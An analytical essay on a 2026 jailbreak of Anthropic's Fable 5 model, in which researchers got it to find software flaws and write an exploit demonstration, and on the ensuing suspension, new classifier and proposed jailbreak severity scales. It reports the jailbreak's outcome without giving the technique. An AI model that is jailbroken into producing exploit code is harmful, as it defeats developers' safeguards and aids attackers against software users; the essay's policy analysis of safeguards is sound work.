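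Researchers at Amazon bypassed the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. After the US government learned of their report, it placed both models under export controls on 12 June, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

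The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *Suspending Fable 5 access* (2026), an anonymous web post, relays an Axios report in which an administration official said another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had raised national security fears. Anthropic saw it as only a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

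Anthropic later ran the same tests on other models. Several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model tested could write the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work, which its classifiers had been blocking as a precaution. It also says that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

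This is good evidence that what Amazon's researchers obtained would have been little use to an attacker. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might have produced something worse if used on harder targets. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the outcome. The officials had to decide within days about a model with exceptional hacking abilities, when the jailbreak's scope was presumably hard to judge. AI Frontiers considers even narrow jailbreaks dangerous in high-risk areas. Still, judging by what is public, withdrawing both models from all users seems disproportionate to a result that Haiku 4.5 could reproduce.

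The remedy was a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique but also interrupts more harmless coding. Anthropic has not published how much more. When the classifier blocks a request, the user is told and gets an answer from Claude Opus 4.8 instead, so a programmer loses the better model for that request but still gets help. Everyone who uses Fable 5 for programming risks these interruptions, in exchange for protection against a technique that, by Anthropic's own account, posed little danger.

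Anthropic again said that full robustness was probably impossible. It expected people to find many minor jailbreaks of Fable 5 and some narrow harmful ones. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak by 30 June. Anthropic said it wanted itself or its partners to be the first to find any major jailbreak, and to fix it before criminals could use it.

### Grading jailbreaks by severity

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble in June on the lack of an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. Its draft scale for cybersecurity, published soon after Fable 5 returned, has five levels, from 0 for informative findings to 4 for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors set the level by summing scores for what the jailbreak adds to existing tools, its breadth, its ease of use and its availability. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first of these gets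 level 0 regardless of its other scores. Assessors may raise the final level if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, but they may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find this flaw would have been severe just before then, when no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would get level 0 today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

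On this scale, Amazon's jailbreak would probably also be rated level 0, or "informative", if Anthropic is right about what weaker models can do, even though the event took a leading model off the market for more than two weeks. Anthropic wrote the draft just after that event, which is a reason for others to check the scale carefully. The principle is still reasonable, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does little harm.

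In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, had proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. Much like Anthropic's draft, it grades them by what they let an attacker do, how widely they apply and how easy they are to use. It is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

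The best argument for grading jailbreaks is the comparison with software flaws. Software companies, which don't promise flawless programs, rank the flaws people report and fix the worst first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the proposal to grade jailbreaks as a sign that AI companies have reached a conclusion that specialists in software flaws reached years ago. If some jailbreaks will always exist, a developer that treated them all alike would have to either ignore most of them or repeatedly withdraw its model.

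AISI also argues that cheaper and less protected models can usually do later whatever the best models can do now. In late 2025, it put the gap between closed and open models at four to eight months. Safeguards on the leading models therefore can't prevent misuse forever, but they can delay it while defenders fix flaws and governments prepare. A scale that compares each jailbreak with the tools already available fits this purpose well, because it gives the highest grades to jailbreaks that would end the delay early.

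However, such a scale is a poor measure of robustness. A jailbreak's grade can fall to zero because a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, even if the original model is no harder to break. A developer could then report fewer severe jailbreaks without improving its defences.

The comparison with software also has limits. A software patch usually removes a flaw for good and rarely inconveniences anyone, whereas retraining a classifier blocks one technique most of the time, may leave close variants working, and can block more innocent requests. A severity scale covers only jailbreaks that somebody has found and reported, so it can't show how many others exist or how hard they would be to find. AI Frontiers argues that outside researchers still lack effective ways to report what they find.

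Grading jailbreaks by severity seems clearly better than what happened in June as a guide to how urgently a developer should respond. It means giving up on eliminating jailbreaks, but most developers had already stopped promising that. The promise that jailbreaks would take too much time or money for most attackers still stands, and a developer can't use severity grades alone to show that it is keeping that promise. That requires measurements like AISI's in hours and FAR.AI's in dollars, repeated on each new model with attackers who are free to adapt.
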